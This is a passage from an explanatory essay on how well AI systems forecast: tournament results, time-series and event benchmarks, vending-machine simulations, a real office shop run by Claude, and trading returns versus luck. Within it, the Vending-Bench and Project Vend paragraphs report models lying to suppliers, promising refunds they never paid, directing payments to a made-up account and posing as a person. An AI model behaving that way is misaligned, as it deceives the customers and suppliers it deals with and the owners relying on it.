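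The Cup's scoring probably helps bots, since it rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, and a program can check the news on every question every day, which few people have time to do. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournament wins to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

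### Cycles, trends and breaks

An overall score can hide large differences in how well AI forecasts different kinds of change. ForecastBench sorts its dataset questions by source, which gives a rough idea of these differences. Murphy tested a search-based system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, against a simple rule that used only how often each type of question had turned out "yes". On dataset questions, the system scored 62.7 and the rule scored 58.3. On market questions, the system scored 83.8 and the market price alone scored 81.5, a difference that chance could explain. These are backtests, but they used dated searches and a check for leaks.

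Murphy found that the language model struggled with seasonal data such as temperatures, which have a strong yearly cycle. For these questions, his system skips the model and uses a short statistical program that looks for similar past cases. The model therefore missed structure in the data that a simpler method used. On share prices, every system performed at chance, as one would expect if prices move almost at random, so we can learn little about AI from that failure.

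Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether language models improve an existing forecast. For data series, they averaged the forecasts of several classical statistical methods, then added the forecasts of four language models, with weights learned from earlier questions. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Series | Questions | Classical methods | With language models added |
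|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and other weather | 78 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| American economic statistics | 214 | 0.168 | 0.160 |
| Armed conflict | 72 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| Share prices | 95 | 0.242 | 0.241 |

Across all 4,974 questions in the study, including those from markets, the best of the four language models had 25% more error on its own than the existing forecasts. Combining it with those forecasts still reduced their error by about 3%, because its mistakes were partly different from theirs. The language models added nothing to the weather forecasts but improved the forecasts of economic statistics, many of which follow slow trends, by about 5%. They were fairly small open models without access to search, and they answered after the event, so newer systems may well add more.

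Specialised AI does better on cyclical data. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) uses live data to test networks trained on many kinds of time series instead of text. One of these networks, Chronos-2, had 14% and 22% less error on two air-temperature series than a rule that repeats the value from one cycle earlier. On wave data, its error was 2% higher than the rule's. Its error on the price of Bitcoin was 43% lower, but the rule is a weak baseline for prices because anyone extrapolating a price would start from the latest one.

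The most informative results on sudden breaks come from *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), in which a model forecasts a series given information about an event that affects it. Skill is the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%, ahead of the best specialised networks at 61–65% and an untuned version of XGBoost at 43%. Across models, skill ranged from 48% to 85% when the events repeated earlier ones and from −7% to 50% when they were new. Linear regression's skill dropped the most, and on new events it did worse than repeating the last value.

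The better models beat simple extrapolation on new events, but by much less than on familiar ones. The test also gives them a large part of the answer. It resembles forecasting electricity demand after a government has announced a lockdown, when the model only has to estimate the effect. The test doesn't measure whether a model would have predicted the lockdown.

### Running a shop for months

In a business, unlike in a forecasting tournament, one bad decision can make later ones harder. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine. It orders stock by e-mail, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather, so demand changes on several timescales, and a good manager can foresee much of the change.

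In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, turning $500 into about $2,200 on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once ended with about $840. But even the best models failed in some runs. Typically, the model assumed that an order had arrived before it had, tried to stock goods that weren't there, and never returned to running the business. These failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone wouldn't have prevented them.

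A second version simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing the year with about $8,000 on average. It earned some of that by lying to suppliers and promising customers refunds that it never paid, so the final balance overstates how well it would have served a real owner. The designers also wrote the rules for how demand changes, so a model can do well without facing the kind of abrupt change that disrupted electricity forecasts in 2020.

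In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Around the first of April, it claimed to be a person who could deliver goods while wearing a blazer.

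Later that year, newer Claude models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly stopped the weekly losses. Anthropic had changed the model and the tools together, so it's unclear which helped. Employees had learned how Claude responded and could still talk it into bad deals, much as spammers learned to get past early filters. No forecasting tournament involves people adapting to the forecaster in this way.

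### Trading, and how much luck can explain

Trading provides a live test with an obvious but noisy score. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22%, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%, and four of the six models lost money. Each model had only one run and could borrow to enlarge its bets, so a repeat could easily have produced a different ranking.

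The AI forecasting companies report better results. FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. A few months of results at that level are too little to show whether the company was skilled or lucky. In an invented example of 100 separate $1,000 bets at even odds, a trader with no skill would win 53 or more, and so gain at least $6,000, about 31% of the time.

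One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying his money about 55,000 times. If the odds were fair, no strategy could give him more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of that. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million of them started with small sums and kept staking everything, up to 18 could do as well by luck, and people would hear about them rather than the losers. In practice few people bet so recklessly for so long, so some skill seems likely. It is harder to tell how much of that skill was the AI's and how much was the developer's.

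Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also describes a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and notes that this could be luck. If such profits are real, they should shrink as more traders use similar systems. A co-founder of Mantic, another forecasting company, told Hürriyet Daily News that customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Market prices will then increasingly reflect the AI systems' forecasts, so beating those prices will become a harder test.

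### Fixed weights and fresh news

The tournament results suggest that a language model needn't fall behind as the world changes, as long as it can look things up. According to the 2022 argument, it should fall behind, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same while people use it. *Telling the Future* describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. In a Metaculus contest about 2025, a bot that combined news searches with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, finished 11th out of 2,975 participants, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports, and the best bot came 9th.

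Metaculus's standard prompt supplies much of what a prospective learner would need. It includes today's date, a summary of recent news, instructions to consider how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The small language models that failed De Silva and colleagues' early test were given none of this and had to answer without reasoning first. A model given the date and recent news is no longer time-agnostic, even though its weights are frozen.

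But this works only for changes that somebody has written about. A newspaper will report a lockdown, but not that a hospital's laboratory has started returning results an hour sooner. An AI system at the hospital would have to detect that change in its own data, and the results on temperatures suggest that language models are still poor at finding patterns in raw numbers unless they can run a statistical program to do it.

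Success on separate questions is also weak evidence that a model can work continuously for months. An agent with a 1% chance each day of making a mistake serious enough to ruin the business would rank highly in a tournament of one-day questions, but over six months it would have an 84% chance of making at least one such mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰). The shop tests are better evidence, but they consist of a few simulated runs per model and a handful of real shops, and most used models that newer ones have since replaced.

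Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasts over several years. No one can check this yet, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.
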